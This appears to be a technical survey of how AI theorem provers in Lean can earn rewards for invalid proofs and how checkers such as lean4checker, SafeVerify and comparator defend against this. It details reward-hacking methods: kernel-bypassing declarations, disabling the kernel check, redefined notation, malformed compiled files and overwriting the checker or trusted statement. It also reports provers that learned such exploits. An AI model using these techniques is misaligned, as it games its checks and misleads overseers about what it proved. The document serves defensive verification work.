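Most of the 39 failures came from `native_decide`. Patel had not told the models to avoid it or heard of it before the test, so these failures show a habit rather than an attempt to get around a rule. By contrast, Sonnet 4.5 occasionally declared axioms after Patel had told it not to.

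The failures were also uneven across benchmarks. Of 139 proofs that compiled, 21 failed, and 11 of those failures were among the 45 proofs from miniF2F. Many miniF2F problems ask for a specific number, and a short computation often settles them. These figures don't rank the three models fairly, because they cover only proofs that compiled and the number of those proofs differs so much between models.

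### ProofGate and the missing DeepSeek proof

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. It used two lists of permitted axioms, a strict one that excludes the compiler axioms and a looser one that includes them.

No proof depended on `sorry`, and all 635 passed on the looser list. On the strict list, all 438 DeepSeek proofs passed, as did 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs. The other 11 were the only ones that used `native_decide`. The audit was also meant to cover Goedel-Prover-V2, but its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

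DeepSeek probably got a perfect score because Yang and colleagues' audit did not include the faulty miniF2F proof from 2025, in which `apply?` hid a missing step. DeepSeek's original release had 439 proofs. In the forum thread on *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, a participant who ran an axiom audit on Lean 4.9.0 reported that 438 passed and only the `apply?` proof failed. Yang and colleagues' total is also 438.

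It is unclear how the faulty proof dropped out of the audit. DeepSeek may have removed the file, since it deleted the same proof from its paper in July 2025. The auditors may also have lost it. They ran each prover's proofs with the version of the library that prover originally used, and on Lean 4.9.0 the audit command can't find the faulty theorem. A script that counted only theorems with a printed list of axioms would have skipped it. Either way, the result of 438 out of 438 is not evidence that the 2025 reports were wrong.

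An audit of published proofs also shows little about what a model writes when someone runs it again. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) generated new proofs with three provers and ran `#print axioms` on every one that compiled. For DeepSeek's 7B model on PutnamBench, with 128 attempts per problem, 8 of the 18 apparent solutions depended on `sorryAx`. When a search procedure guided the same number of attempts, 19 of 44 did. They found no proofs that depended on `sorryAx` from the Goedel or Kimina models, and none from DeepSeek's model on the miniF2F test set.

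Vamshi and Yang say that all of those proofs had passed a source-level scan for `sorry`. Their audit looked only for `sorryAx`, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining proofs used native evaluation.

### Whether native evaluation should count

One of the proofs SafeVerify rejected was of Putnam 1990 A6, a problem about pairs of subsets S and T of the numbers from 1 to 10. A pair is admissible if every element of S is larger than the size of T, and every element of T is larger than the size of S. The formal statement is that there are 17,711 admissible pairs. The model's entire proof was `native_decide`, with a comment explaining that the search space is finite. There are 2¹⁰ choices for each subset, so the program had to check about a million pairs.

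The answer is correct, and nothing in the proof exploits a mismatch. Patel's objection was that brute force is "not really fair play" on a Putnam problem, since contestants can't do it. A contestant could reason as follows. If S has i elements and T has j, then S consists of i of the 10 − j numbers above j, and T consists of j of the 10 − i numbers above i. The number of admissible pairs with these sizes is therefore

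C(10 − j, i) × C(10 − i, j),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up over all i and j gives 17,711. A Lean proof along these lines would need native evaluation for nothing, because the kernel can easily add up 121 small products. But the model would first have to prove the formula, and finding such a formula is much of what the problem tests.

This objection is about what a benchmark should measure, and it would also apply to brute force inside the kernel. It is a weak objection to the proof of gcd(90, 92) = 2 in the same collection. The doubts about trust apply to both proofs. Contributors argued about those doubts in *Automated verification of native_decide*, a thread that GasStationManager (2025) started the same month.

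Mirek Olšák argued that Lean should eventually trust native evaluation, because the kernel can't compete with compiled code on large computations. Olšák proposed proving the compiler correct and restricting the tactic to vetted replacements. Böving rejected the first idea because the developers would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed the compiler, and thought a separate, trustworthy evaluator was more realistic. Böving also said that some users need compiled code because a solver's certificate may run to hundreds of megabytes, and either the certificate or a record of every checking step would overwhelm the kernel.

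GasStationManager proposed counting a use of `native_decide` as verified once someone proves the same statement without it. GasStationManager also wrote instructions for a coding agent to make such replacements, and tried them on solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by Aristotle, another AI prover, and on a few of Kimina's miniF2F proofs. All the attempts eventually succeeded, but they mostly involved small calculations, so they don't address Böving's point about large certificates.

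The kernel can check some large computations if the author prepares them carefully. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) checks a conjecture about consecutive powerful numbers, which are numbers divisible by the square of each of their prime factors. It splits the work into 3,524 certificates, and its main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The certificates are too demanding to rerun in the project's automatic tests, so the tests rely on stored records of earlier runs.

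For research, either choice can be reasonable if the author reports it. The paper on the eleven-variable inequality states that its result depends on the compiler, and it includes standalone Python programs that repeat the exact checks. Leniency is harder to justify in a training harness, because the policy chooses what to compile and earns the same reward for exploiting a mismatch as for a correct calculation. Lean's mathematical library bans `native_decide`, and Morrison wanted AI provers to leave it off by default. A harness that follows this rule will reject some correct proofs, but GasStationManager's trial suggests that the policy can often find another proof for the small ones.

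## Proof files that run code and change the environment

Native evaluation adds an axiom that an audit can find. But a Lean file can also run code that alters the environment, and a proof of `False` obtained this way may depend on no axioms.

This is possible because a Lean file is a program. As The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains, Lean works through a file one command at a time. It parses a command, elaborates it, and then reads the next command in whatever state results. An earlier command may have added new syntax as well as new definitions, so it can change how Lean reads everything after it. Elaborating a command can also run arbitrary code, including code that reads and writes files. Four kinds of code matter here:

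- Macros can turn a harmless-looking command into an axiom, as in the AXLE example.
- Tactics can do other things while they run, besides constructing proof terms.
- Custom commands can change anything in the environment. They can also replace Lean's own commands, including `theorem` and `#print axioms`.
- Initialisation blocks hold code that runs when another file imports the one that contains them.

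Ordinary Lean projects use all four, so a harness can't simply ban them. How much they matter depends on who wrote the file. Lean's guidance on validating proofs distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who set out to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category.

### Declarations that skip the kernel

Lean normally has its kernel check each new declaration before adding it to the environment. But the environment is a Lean data structure, and Lean code can modify it. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) demonstrated this with a short custom command that added a theorem called `falso`, whose statement was `False`, without sending it to the kernel. Later proofs could cite it like any other theorem, because Lean does not re-check what is already in the environment.

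Kevin Buzzard, who was planning to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, ran an axiom audit on a theorem that cited `falso`. The audit accurately reported no axioms, because the environment listed `falso` as a theorem and its supposed proof contained no reference to an axiom. Buzzard asked what would happen if someone claimed that the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used the same trick.

Lean 3 did not have this problem. Carneiro explained in the same thread that its environment was a C++ object that Lean code could change only through a fixed set of functions. Lean 4 dropped this restriction to let users program almost every part of the system. Carneiro had known about the trick for some time and did not consider it a soundness bug, because it bypasses the kernel rather than getting it to accept an invalid proof.

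Wieser worried that badly written automation might accidentally add declarations without sending them to the kernel. Carneiro thought this practically impossible, because it requires a low-level function that ordinary code never uses.

A policy in training doesn't need to intend anything, though. Lean also has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's type check. In *FRO's new verifier*, a thread about the tool that became comparator, Rute (2025) describes a model that learns from feedback that a proof passed the tactics but failed in the kernel, and then disables the kernel. If this happened rarely enough, the developers might never notice.

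AXLE's verification tool would not catch a declaration inserted without a kernel check. To save time, the tool assumes that every declaration went through the kernel, and Xin and colleagues show that it accepts an inserted proof of `False` from lean4checker's test suite. They also tested 1,000 requests from the service's own traffic and found no invalid proof that their tool accepted but comparator or SafeVerify rejected. SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that their tool accepted, but only because of the internal names that Lean gives to private helper declarations. Comparator ran out of time on 62. They describe the tool's users as cooperating clients, so this sample gives little evidence about a policy that earns a reward for every accepted proof. Yet they also recommend the tool for reinforcement learning. This calls for caution because they report that a coding agent assembled the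 keyword `axiom` from two fragments, and inserting a declaration takes much the same skill.

### How replay works

Replay removes this whole class of manipulation. Morrison posted a prototype within a day of Limperg's message and released it as lean4checker on 26 September 2023. It works as follows:

1. The re-checker reads the declarations that Lean stored when it built the file. It does not elaborate the source again, so the file's macros, tactics and commands play no part.
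2. It sets up a starting environment, which is either empty or contains only what the file imports.
3. It takes the stored declarations one at a time, dealing first with any others that a declaration refers to.
4. It sends each definition, theorem and axiom to the kernel, which runs the same tests as it would on a new declaration. If the kernel rejects one, the check fails.
5. Inductive types need an extra step. An author defines such a type by listing its constructors, the basic ways to make an element. For the natural numbers these are zero and "successor of". The kernel then generates a recursor, the rule for induction on the type. According to the documentation for the replay function in Lean, replay does not send stored constructors and recursors to the kernel, but checks that they are identical to the ones that the kernel produces from the type's definition.

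The stored record for `falso` had the proposition `False` where a proof of `False` should be, so the kernel reports a type mismatch when replay reaches that record. Kyle Miller suggested a harder case, in which the inserted declarations refer to each other in a circle. Such declarations can get past a program that examines each one in the finished environment, but they fail under replay because the first to reach the kernel must cite another that isn't there yet.

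Re-checkers therefore do not inherit unchecked declarations the way they inherit `cheat`, because a theorem has to come with a proof they can check. An attacker could relabel `falso` as an axiom, which replay would accept, but an axiom audit would list it.

The first version of lean4checker left open a third possibility, inserting a false constructor. A constructor has no proof to check, and an audit does not count it as an axiom. Böving asked about this on the day of the release. The tool ignored stored constructors because the kernel regenerates the real ones, so a false constructor disappeared during replay and any theorem in the same file that used it failed. But when the tool checked a second file that imported the first, it started from the first file's stored environment, which still contained the false constructor. Within two hours, Morrison had added the comparison in step 5.

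### A changed meaning for familiar notation

Replay establishes that each declaration is valid. It can't establish that a theorem's statement means what a reader takes it to mean.

Lean uses the plus sign for numbers, matrices, polynomials and other types. During elaboration, Lean looks for an instance, a declaration that defines an operation such as addition for a particular type. An author can declare a new instance for a type that already has one, and Lean normally uses the newer one. A local instance applies only until the end of the current section or file.

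In Rute's example, a local instance makes `+` on the natural numbers mean multiplication. The next theorem states `1 + 0 = 0`, and its proof is `rfl`, which has the kernel compute both sides. The file compiles, lean4checker accepts it, and an axiom audit reports nothing. Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

The kernel, however, never receives a plus sign. Leaving out some types and the encoding of the numerals, it receives this statement:

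```lean
HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instNatAdd) 1 0 = 0
```

`HAdd.hAdd` is the general addition function that the plus sign stands for, and `instNatAdd` is Rute's local instance. The table compares this with the same text in an ordinary session.

| | Ordinary session | After the local instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the author writes | `1 + 0 = 0` | `1 + 0 = 0` |
| Instance that elaboration finds | `instAddNat` | `instNatAdd` |
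| Operation after unfolding | `Nat.add 1 0` | `Nat.mul 1 0` |
| Value of the left-hand side | 1 | 0 |
| Result of the proof by `rfl` | Fails | Succeeds |

The theorem states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel is right to accept it. A second kernel would receive the same term and accept it too.

Unlike `cheat`, this theorem can't be used to prove anything else that is false. The library's theorem that 1 + 0 = 1 is about `Nat.add`, so it doesn't contradict Rute's theorem. If someone cites Rute's theorem in a later file as a fact about ordinary addition, Lean rejects the citation because the two statements differ. The theorem misleads only people and programs that rely on its printed form. That is enough to earn reward in training, because the policy only has to get the theorem accepted and gains nothing from building on it.

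Changing what a name refers to has a similar effect. In an example from Xin and colleagues, the file defines a function `hack.sqrt` that returns its input unchanged, makes the bare name `sqrt` refer to it, and then proves `sqrt 4 = 4`. This is easier to notice than a changed instance, because the full name `hack.sqrt` appears when Lean prints the statement. AXLE's tool rejects the theorem because its statement doesn't match the trusted one, which uses the real square root.

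Participants in Limperg's thread disagreed about how likely a reader is to notice such changes. Buzzard was not worried about misleading notation, because the statement of a theorem like Fermat's is short and easy to check, however long the proof. Wieser answered that an instance hidden among a million lines could make every sum equal 5, which would give a proof of 2 + 2 = 5. A reader can inspect the instances behind a statement, but Wieser said the record of how Lean found them often runs to thousands of lines.

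Geoffrey Irving suggested redefining numbers, addition and powers from scratch in a separate file, then using the suspicious theorem to prove the same theorem about the new numbers. Martin Dvořák sketched such a file for Fermat's Last Theorem. Irving then pointed out that the sketch was unsound as written because it began by importing the untrusted file, whose syntax and instances can affect the supposedly trusted part.

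*Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, describes further variants. An author can redefine something deep in the chain of definitions, where a referee is unlikely to look, or name a modified definition with lookalike Unicode characters. The chapter notes that all of these declarations may be logically sound, in which case a minimal type checker would accept them. It refers readers to a 2012 paper by Freek Wiedijk on "Pollack consistency", which concerns whether users can be misled about what a system has proved.

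One kind of redefinition can cause errors in the kernel itself. Kernels use built-in arithmetic for `Nat.add` because unfolding its definition on large numbers would be very slow. This is correct only if `Nat.add` in the environment is addition. A submission that replaced Lean's basic library with an altered one could make the built-in arithmetic give different results from the definition. According to *Future work and open issues*, a later chapter of the same book, the Lean community had not settled on how an external checker should confirm these definitions without trusting the export program.

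In October 2025 Böving acknowledged that a solution could in principle alter a part of the basic library that the trusted statement didn't use, though he thought the attack unlikely. Comparator now closes this gap. According to Lean's documentation, it always compares the declarations that the kernel treats specially, whether or not the statement mentions them.

### Trusted imports and missing theorems

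A re-checker that starts from a file's imports assumes those imports are correct. lean4checker does this by default. Its final documentation, Reservoir's *Deprecated*, describes a `--fresh` option that replays everything, including imports, into an empty environment. This can be much slower because it runs on a single thread. Lean4Lean has the same option and, according to its Reservoir page, also assumes that all imports are correct when the option is not used.

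Suppose a submission has two files. `Helper` inserts `falso` without a kernel check, and `Main` imports `Helper` and uses `falso` to prove the theorem. A default replay of `Main` alone succeeds, because `falso` is already in the starting environment. A fresh replay of `Main` fails when it reaches `falso`.

The operator can also catch this with less computation by adding a default check of `Helper`, which fails. More generally, if every file passes relative to its imports, and nobody changes a file between checks, no unchecked declaration is left anywhere in the chain. As Carneiro pointed out in Rute's thread, skipping imports is fine as long as another run has checked them.

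Carneiro pointed out that SafeVerify trusted the imports of the submitted file, so an author who controlled an import could put anything in it. GasStationManager replied that this was safe for the tool's original purpose, where each submission was a single file saved into a fixed installation, and proposed that for larger submissions the tool replay all imports except those on a list of trusted libraries. AXLE's public service avoids the problem by accepting only a fixed set of imports, typically just Lean's mathematical library.

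A missing theorem, as in the DeepSeek case, also doesn't make replay fail, so the checker has to look for the theorem by name.

### Attacks on the checking machine

A submission's code can also interfere with the computer that checks it. The simplest way is through an import, because Lean runs the initialisation code of everything a file imports before it elaborates the file's first command.

A harness might compile a submission and then run a short file of its own that imports the submission and prints the axioms of the main theorem. The submission can interfere with this audit even though the harness wrote the file. Its initialisation code runs before the audit starts, and the import also brings in its syntax, which may include a new version of `#print axioms`. A safer audit uses a separate program that examines the replayed declarations without running any of the submission's code. SafeVerify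 audits the replayed environment for this reason.

Carneiro examined lean4checker in 2023 and found no way for a submission to run its own code at initialisation and affect the check. The remaining risk was that a file could corrupt the checker's memory.

Lean's compiled `.olean` files make that possible. They store declarations exactly as they appear in memory, including pointers from one object to another. Lean loads a file by mapping it straight into memory and following the pointers, without checking that the contents are well formed. This is fast, but Breitner warned in Limperg's thread that a "poisonous" file could exploit the missing check.

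In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) used code that Lean labels unsafe to create a natural number in a form that ordinary Lean code could never produce. The kernel's built-in arithmetic then gave the contradictory result that the number was neither at most a certain bound nor above it. From this contradiction Hanson "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom audit listed only `propext`, one of the three standard axioms, and both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof. SafeVerify also compares the theorem with a trusted statement, but this check could not detect the exploit because the statement was correct.

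GasStationManager argued that the kernel should handle such numbers safely if it has built-in arithmetic for them. Böving thought no general fix was possible, because the kernel can't guard against every bad pointer. Böving also considered the numbers a distraction, and thought a carefully built compiled file could almost certainly achieve the same effect in other ways.

GasStationManager blocked the exploit that Hanson used. SafeVerify was already supposed to reject unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after replay, which had silently skipped them. It now checks before replay. If Böving is right, this stops only one exploit, and any checker that loads compiled files from an untrusted source remains vulnerable to others of the same kind.

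### Text exports and sandboxes

Hanson's proof did not fool comparator, which never loads the submission's compiled file into its own memory. A separate program writes the declarations out as text, and comparator rebuilds each object from that text in the normal way. The strange number appeared in the text as 4,294,967,296, so comparator rebuilt it as an ordinary number of that size. Because that number is well below the bound, one of the two contradictory claims was false, and the kernel rejected the proof.

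The export program, which writes the text, has to load the compiled file, so an attacker might take control of it. Böving therefore designed comparator so that the export program runs in a separate process and can only send text to comparator. The kernel rejects the text if it describes an invalid proof, and a valid proof of the right theorem is still valid even if an attacker wrote the text. If the two programs shared a process, an attacker might be able to make comparator print "accept" without checking anything.

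However, a text format does not protect the files on the machine. Anne Baanen pointed out in Limperg's thread that a Lean file can replace the lean4checker program with one that always approves. Niels Voss imagined a submission that modifies the Lean installation under the guise of repairing it. A subtler attack is to edit the file that states the theorem to be proved, so that even an unmodified checker accepts a proof of the wrong theorem.

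Defending against these attacks requires a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program can access. Comparator builds and exports each submission in a sandbox that lets the submission read the file system but write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files. Comparator also builds and exports the trusted statement before compiling the submission, so later changes to the statement's compiled file have no effect. SafeVerify's documentation on Reservoir says the tool doesn't cover attacks on the file system and advises users to compile submissions in a sandbox first. Axiom Math's service runs each request in its own sandboxed process, which can't access the network or write files. This also prevents one submission from leaving behind anything that affects the next.

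According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, Lewis's autograder gets the same protection by using comparator to rebuild each student's work in a sandbox and check the exported text.

Sandboxes can also have bugs. According to Comparator's documentation, users should run the tool inside a second layer of restrictions because the sandbox program has a vulnerability, which a later version of Linux is due to fix. They should also avoid compiling the submission outside the sandbox beforehand, because its code could then alter the trusted statement.

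In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on problems posed by Paul Erdős, said that this last condition didn't fit a solution file that someone edits and compiles for a long time before it is finished. Rute suggested keeping the trusted statement somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. Rute also thought that the rule guards against attacks that the AI of the time and almost all Lean users couldn't carry out, so breaking it was not a serious problem for honest work. That is reasonable advice for Alexeev but poor advice for a training harness, because it relies on a limit in the model's abilities, and training is meant to extend those abilities.

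A second kernel would not have helped against most of these problems. If it reads the same compiled file, it is exposed to the same malformed objects. The nanoda kernel avoids them because it reads exported text, not because it is a different kernel. Adding more kernels also doesn't help if someone has replaced the trusted statement, since they would all correctly confirm a proof of the replacement.

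### Manipulations and checks

In this table, "yes" means the check exposes the manipulation by itself. Code that overwrites files can defeat all four checks, so stopping it requires a sandbox or running the checks on a separate machine.

| Manipulation | Compilation | Axiom audit | Replay | Comparison with a trusted statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A macro that declares an axiom | No | Yes | No | No |
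| A theorem inserted without a kernel check | No | No | Yes | No |
| A false constructor inserted in the same way | No | No | Yes, since September 2023 | No |
| An unchecked theorem in an import | No | No | Only if replay covers the import | No |
| A local instance that changes `+` | No | No | No | Yes |
| A new definition under a familiar name, such as `sqrt` | No | No | No | Yes |
| A new `#print axioms` that hides an axiom | No | Only if a separate program runs the audit | No | No |
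| A theorem missing from the environment | No | Yes, because the audit can't find it | No | Yes |
| A malformed object in a compiled file | No | No | Only if replay starts from exported text | No |
| Code that overwrites the checker or the trusted statement | No | No | No | No |

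## How training harnesses enforce the rules and what it costs

No single check in the table above exposes every manipulation, so a harness has to require several at once. It can compute the reward for a submission as a product,

R = C × E × S × A × P

where each factor is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it does not:

- C: the file compiles.
- E: the environment contains a theorem with the required name.
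- S: the theorem's statement matches the one in the trusted challenge file.
- A: every axiom the theorem depends on is on the permitted-axiom list.
- P: replay succeeds.

The next table shows what a policy could submit if a harness omitted one condition and enforced the other four. The problem requires a theorem called `target`.

| Omitted condition | Submission that earns the reward |
| --- | --- |
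| C, the file compiles | A correct proof of `target` in a file with errors elsewhere |
| E, the theorem exists | An empty file |
| S, the statement matches | `theorem target : True := trivial` |
| A, the axioms are permitted | The right statement with `sorry` as its proof |
| P, replay succeeds | The right statement, inserted without a kernel check |

The last four submissions contain no mathematics and work on every problem. The empty file earns the reward only if the other checks pass when there is nothing to examine, as lean4checker does. The harness therefore needs positive evidence that each condition is met.

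Compilation matters least for soundness. If the replayed environment contains the right theorem with permitted axioms, an error elsewhere in the file can't make the theorem false. Checking compilation first is still worthwhile because it removes most failed attempts with little compute.

Giving partial credit for meeting only some of the conditions is risky. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a system that trains models to write specifications for existing programs. A candidate earns nothing if it changes the program, contains an `assume` statement (which takes a fact as given), or offers a trivial specification, such as the guarantee "true". Without the last rule, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

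A reward of 1 still means only that the policy proved the statement in the challenge file. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a specification. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers over several turns. On the remaining tasks, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

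### What published systems check

According to *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof all appear to use the proof checker's result directly as the reward. How safe that is depends on which conditions the checker enforces. DeepSeek's harness looked for errors and sorry warnings, which covers C and part of A. It did not check E, so the `apply?` proofs passed.

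*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that combines a larger part, such as 1.0, for whether the proof compiles and a smaller part, such as 0.2, for using the required format. Its account of the reward mentions neither axioms nor the theorem's statement. One of the team's two starting models was DeepSeek's 7B prover, the small model that had learned the `apply?` exploit. The team ran its experiments in DeepSeek's testing environment on Lean 4.9.0, a version where the exploit works. If their harness also judged proofs by Lean's messages, the exploit would have continued to earn rewards.

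*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives a proof an outcome reward of 1 if it "passes the Lean verifier" within 15 seconds. It also scores the individual tactics of a failed proof, with one score for every tactic before the first error and another for every tactic from the error onwards. It treats a tactic that raises no error as a verified step. But `sorry` raises a warning, not an error, so it would count as a verified step unless the harness filters it out separately.

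Some systems outside training check more. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built an agent that revises a proof until it passes. Their program rejects proofs that fail to compile or contain `sorry`, an added axiom or a suggestion tactic such as `apply?`. A language model then checks that the statement is unchanged. AXLE's `verify_proof` tool enforces every condition except P, which it omits by design.

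Comparator enforces all five. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Johan Commelin calls it the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. The main obstacle to using it in training is speed.

### AXLE's comparison of three checkers

Xin and colleagues measured the difference on 1,000 random requests from AXLE's production traffic, each pairing a formal statement with a candidate proof. They ran all three tools on the same type of machine, with 16 virtual processors. Each tool handled four requests at a time, with a limit of 600 seconds per request.

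| | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | comparator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Requests per second | 0.43 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Requests with a verdict | 100% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Time for 10,000 proofs on one machine | 6.5 hours | 26 hours | 107 hours |

The last row is 10,000 divided by the requests per second. Comparator's median is about 99 times that of `verify_proof`, but its throughput is only about 17 times lower, because some proofs are slow under every tool. Throughput determines the cost of a training run.

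SafeVerify and comparator reload the imported library for every request and then replay declarations through the kernel, while `verify_proof` does neither. Comparator's sandbox and text export take additional time. SafeVerify trusts imports, so it has fewer declarations to replay, which may partly explain why it is faster than comparator.

`verify_proof` agreed with comparator on all 938 requests for which comparator reached a verdict, and with SafeVerify on 992 of 999. In the other seven cases, SafeVerify rejected a valid proof because of the way Lean names private declarations.

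An author can mark a helper definition as private so that other files can't use it by name. Internally, Lean adds the name of the surrounding module to the helper's name. In the example from Xin and colleagues, the challenge file and the submission both contain a private definition called `castForm`, and Lean stores the two copies as

```
_private.Target.0.Paper.castForm
_private.Submission.0.Paper.castForm
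```

SafeVerify looks in the submission for every declaration in the challenge file. It doesn't find `_private.Target.0.Paper.castForm`, so it reports a missing declaration and rejects the whole submission. In all seven cases, the target theorem was present and correct, and comparator accepted the submission.

The seven errors are 12% of the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` accepted, though only a small share of the 999 requests. In training, they would also cluster by problem, because SafeVerify rejects every attempt at a problem whose challenge file contains a private helper. A group of identical rewards gives GRPO no training signal. Compiling both files under the same module name should avoid these rejections.

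### What the agreement leaves open

`verify_proof` and comparator agreed on all 938 proofs, but only the 58 that both accepted are evidence that `verify_proof` doesn't accept bad proofs. Both tools rejected the other 880, and a rejected proof can't be a false acceptance. If 1 in 20 of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts were bad, a random sample of 58 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time.

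A larger sample of the same traffic would narrow that range but would not settle the question for training. AXLE's cooperating clients have no reason to insert declarations without a kernel check, while a policy would be rewarded for doing so. A more informative test would run both tools on the proofs a policy produces throughout a training run and count the disagreements.

### A two-stage design

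The time strict checking takes depends on how many proofs need it. Running comparator on a batch of 10,000 proofs, a little more than the 8,192 that DeepSeek's policy wrote in each iteration, would take one machine 107 hours, or 107 machines one hour. About 620 of the 10,000 would end without a verdict.

But a harness needs comparator only for proofs that might earn a reward. It can run `verify_proof` on everything, give 0 to whatever fails, and send the rest to comparator:

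1. The fast check takes 10,000 / 0.43 seconds, or 6.5 hours.
2. In the sample, 58 of 938 proofs passed, or 6.2%. At that rate, 618 of the 10,000 go on to comparator.
3. Comparator takes 618 / 0.026 seconds for these, or 6.6 hours.

The total is about 13 hours, twice the time for the fast check alone and an eighth of the time for comparator alone. The fast check can't cause a false acceptance, because the policy earns a reward only for proofs that comparator accepts. False rejections are possible, though none occurred among the 938.

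This calculation assumes that both stages run on the same type of machine and that comparator takes as long on a proof that passes the fast check as on the average request. Accepted proofs may take longer than average, because comparator can reject some proofs before replay. They may also take less time, because the average includes 62 requests that ran for the full 600 seconds without a verdict, and the fast check would have removed nearly all of those. `verify_proof` accepted 58 of the 999 requests that SafeVerify could judge and also 58 of the 938 that comparator could judge, so it can have accepted at most one of the 62.

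The requests that timed out took 37,200 seconds. Xin and colleagues report a total of 151,267 seconds for comparator, which appears to add together the times of the four requests running in parallel. If so, about a quarter of that time went to requests that never produced a verdict.

The total depends most on the assumed pass rate. If a fraction p of 10,000 proofs pass the fast check, the total is roughly 6.5 + 107p hours.

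| Share passing the fast check | Hours for 10,000 proofs |
| --- | --- |
| 6.2%, as in AXLE's sample | 13 |
| 12.5% | 20 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 94% | 107, the same as comparator alone |

Pass rates are often higher in training than in AXLE's traffic. Ji and colleagues kept only problems that their model solved in between an eighth and a half of its attempts. At those rates the two-stage design would take 20 to 60 hours, and longer as the policy improved. A harness could shorten this by sending comparator only one or two passing proofs per problem, but the policy would then be rewarded for some proofs that comparator hadn't checked.

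The two stages should run on separate machines, because the fast check compiles the policy's code before comparator does, and that code could alter the challenge file.

### The debate over replay in training

In the 2025 thread where Rute proposed an official proof-checking tool, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected that one tool would not suit everyone. Bailey argued that full replay is appropriate for a component of a paper or a high-profile claim, but not for an AI training loop, because it can take a lot of time and computing. Bailey also expected AI developers to differ in how they wanted to structure and pay for training, and to put those preferences ahead of any common standard.

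Rute agreed about the trade-off and sorted the existing checks into four levels:

1. Messages from an editor or an interactive session, which are the most prone to bugs.
2. An ordinary build, which is very reliable but open to manipulation by code in the file.
3. A build followed by replay, using stored copies of libraries.
4. A build and replay of everything from scratch, which is the slowest and most secure.

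Rute thought that the third level, extended to check axioms and statements, might be fast enough for AI training. The fourth would be for nightly or weekly checks and for final results. In GasStationManager's thread a few days later, Rute proposed that training loops use a fast checker and that every claimed benchmark result pass a strict one. If a strict check contradicts a faster one, there is a bug or an exploit, and the developers can fix the faster check.

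AXLE's figures, from a year later, support Bailey's view on replaying every attempt. But they don't rule out replay in training, because most attempts fail and a failed attempt needs no replay. At a pass rate of 6%, adding strict checks to the fast check doubles the compute used for verification. That may be a small part of the total, since training also uses compute to generate the proofs.

### Exploits that earn rewards before anyone looks

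The weakness of nightly checks is the delay. Suppose a harness trains on the fast check's results and replays a random tenth of the accepted proofs. If an exploit has occurred k times, the chance that the replays missed every instance is 0.9ᵏ. That chance is 90% after one instance, about 48% after seven, and below 10% only after 22, all of which training has rewarded.

GRPO and its variant DAPO, which Ji and colleagues use, also reinforce a lone success on a hard problem unusually strongly. DAPO ignores a problem if all 24 attempts at it get the same verdict, so a problem that the policy can't solve has no effect on training until one attempt passes by cheating.

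Rute expected a blatant exploit, such as turning off the kernel's type check, to take over quickly and ruin the model, so developers would notice and not release it. Rute worried more about subtle exploits because they can persist unnoticed. GasStationManager feared that a model might learn an exploit that nobody found until the model was in use, where it could "prove" that its code does one thing when it does another.

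Experiments outside Lean support the general concern. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training runs in which the experimenters could compute the true reward for every output. Training against a verifier that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every replication run, and the loss was statistically significant in most. However, an exploit doesn't always spread. In a simulation from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), two set-ups began with the same acceptance rate and share of hacks, but correctness soon declined in one and kept rising in the other. They differed only in how the rejected answers compared with the accepted ones. An operator therefore can't predict from an exploit's initial frequency whether it will take over.

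GasStationManager suggested an alarm for use during training. The operator adds statements known to be false, called canaries, and any accepted proof of one reveals a fault in the checker. A variant includes both a statement and its negation, so nobody has to know which one is true. Exploits like `cheat` or an inserted declaration would be easy to catch this way because they can prove anything.

Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove something obviously false, so the canaries need to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every version of a model that a canary catches, they may end up selecting models that cheat only on other problems. After an alarm, it is safer to fix the checker, return to a version of the model from before the exploit appeared, and avoid using canary results to choose between models.

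### Isolation between requests and fixed versions

Loading Lean's mathematical library takes several seconds, so a fast harness keeps it in memory between proofs. It must then prevent one proof from affecting the next. Attempts on the same problem tend to arrive together, and if one attempt's code changes the shared session, a later attempt may pass because of it. The harness would then wrongly reward the later attempt, and might record the one that manipulated the session as a failure.

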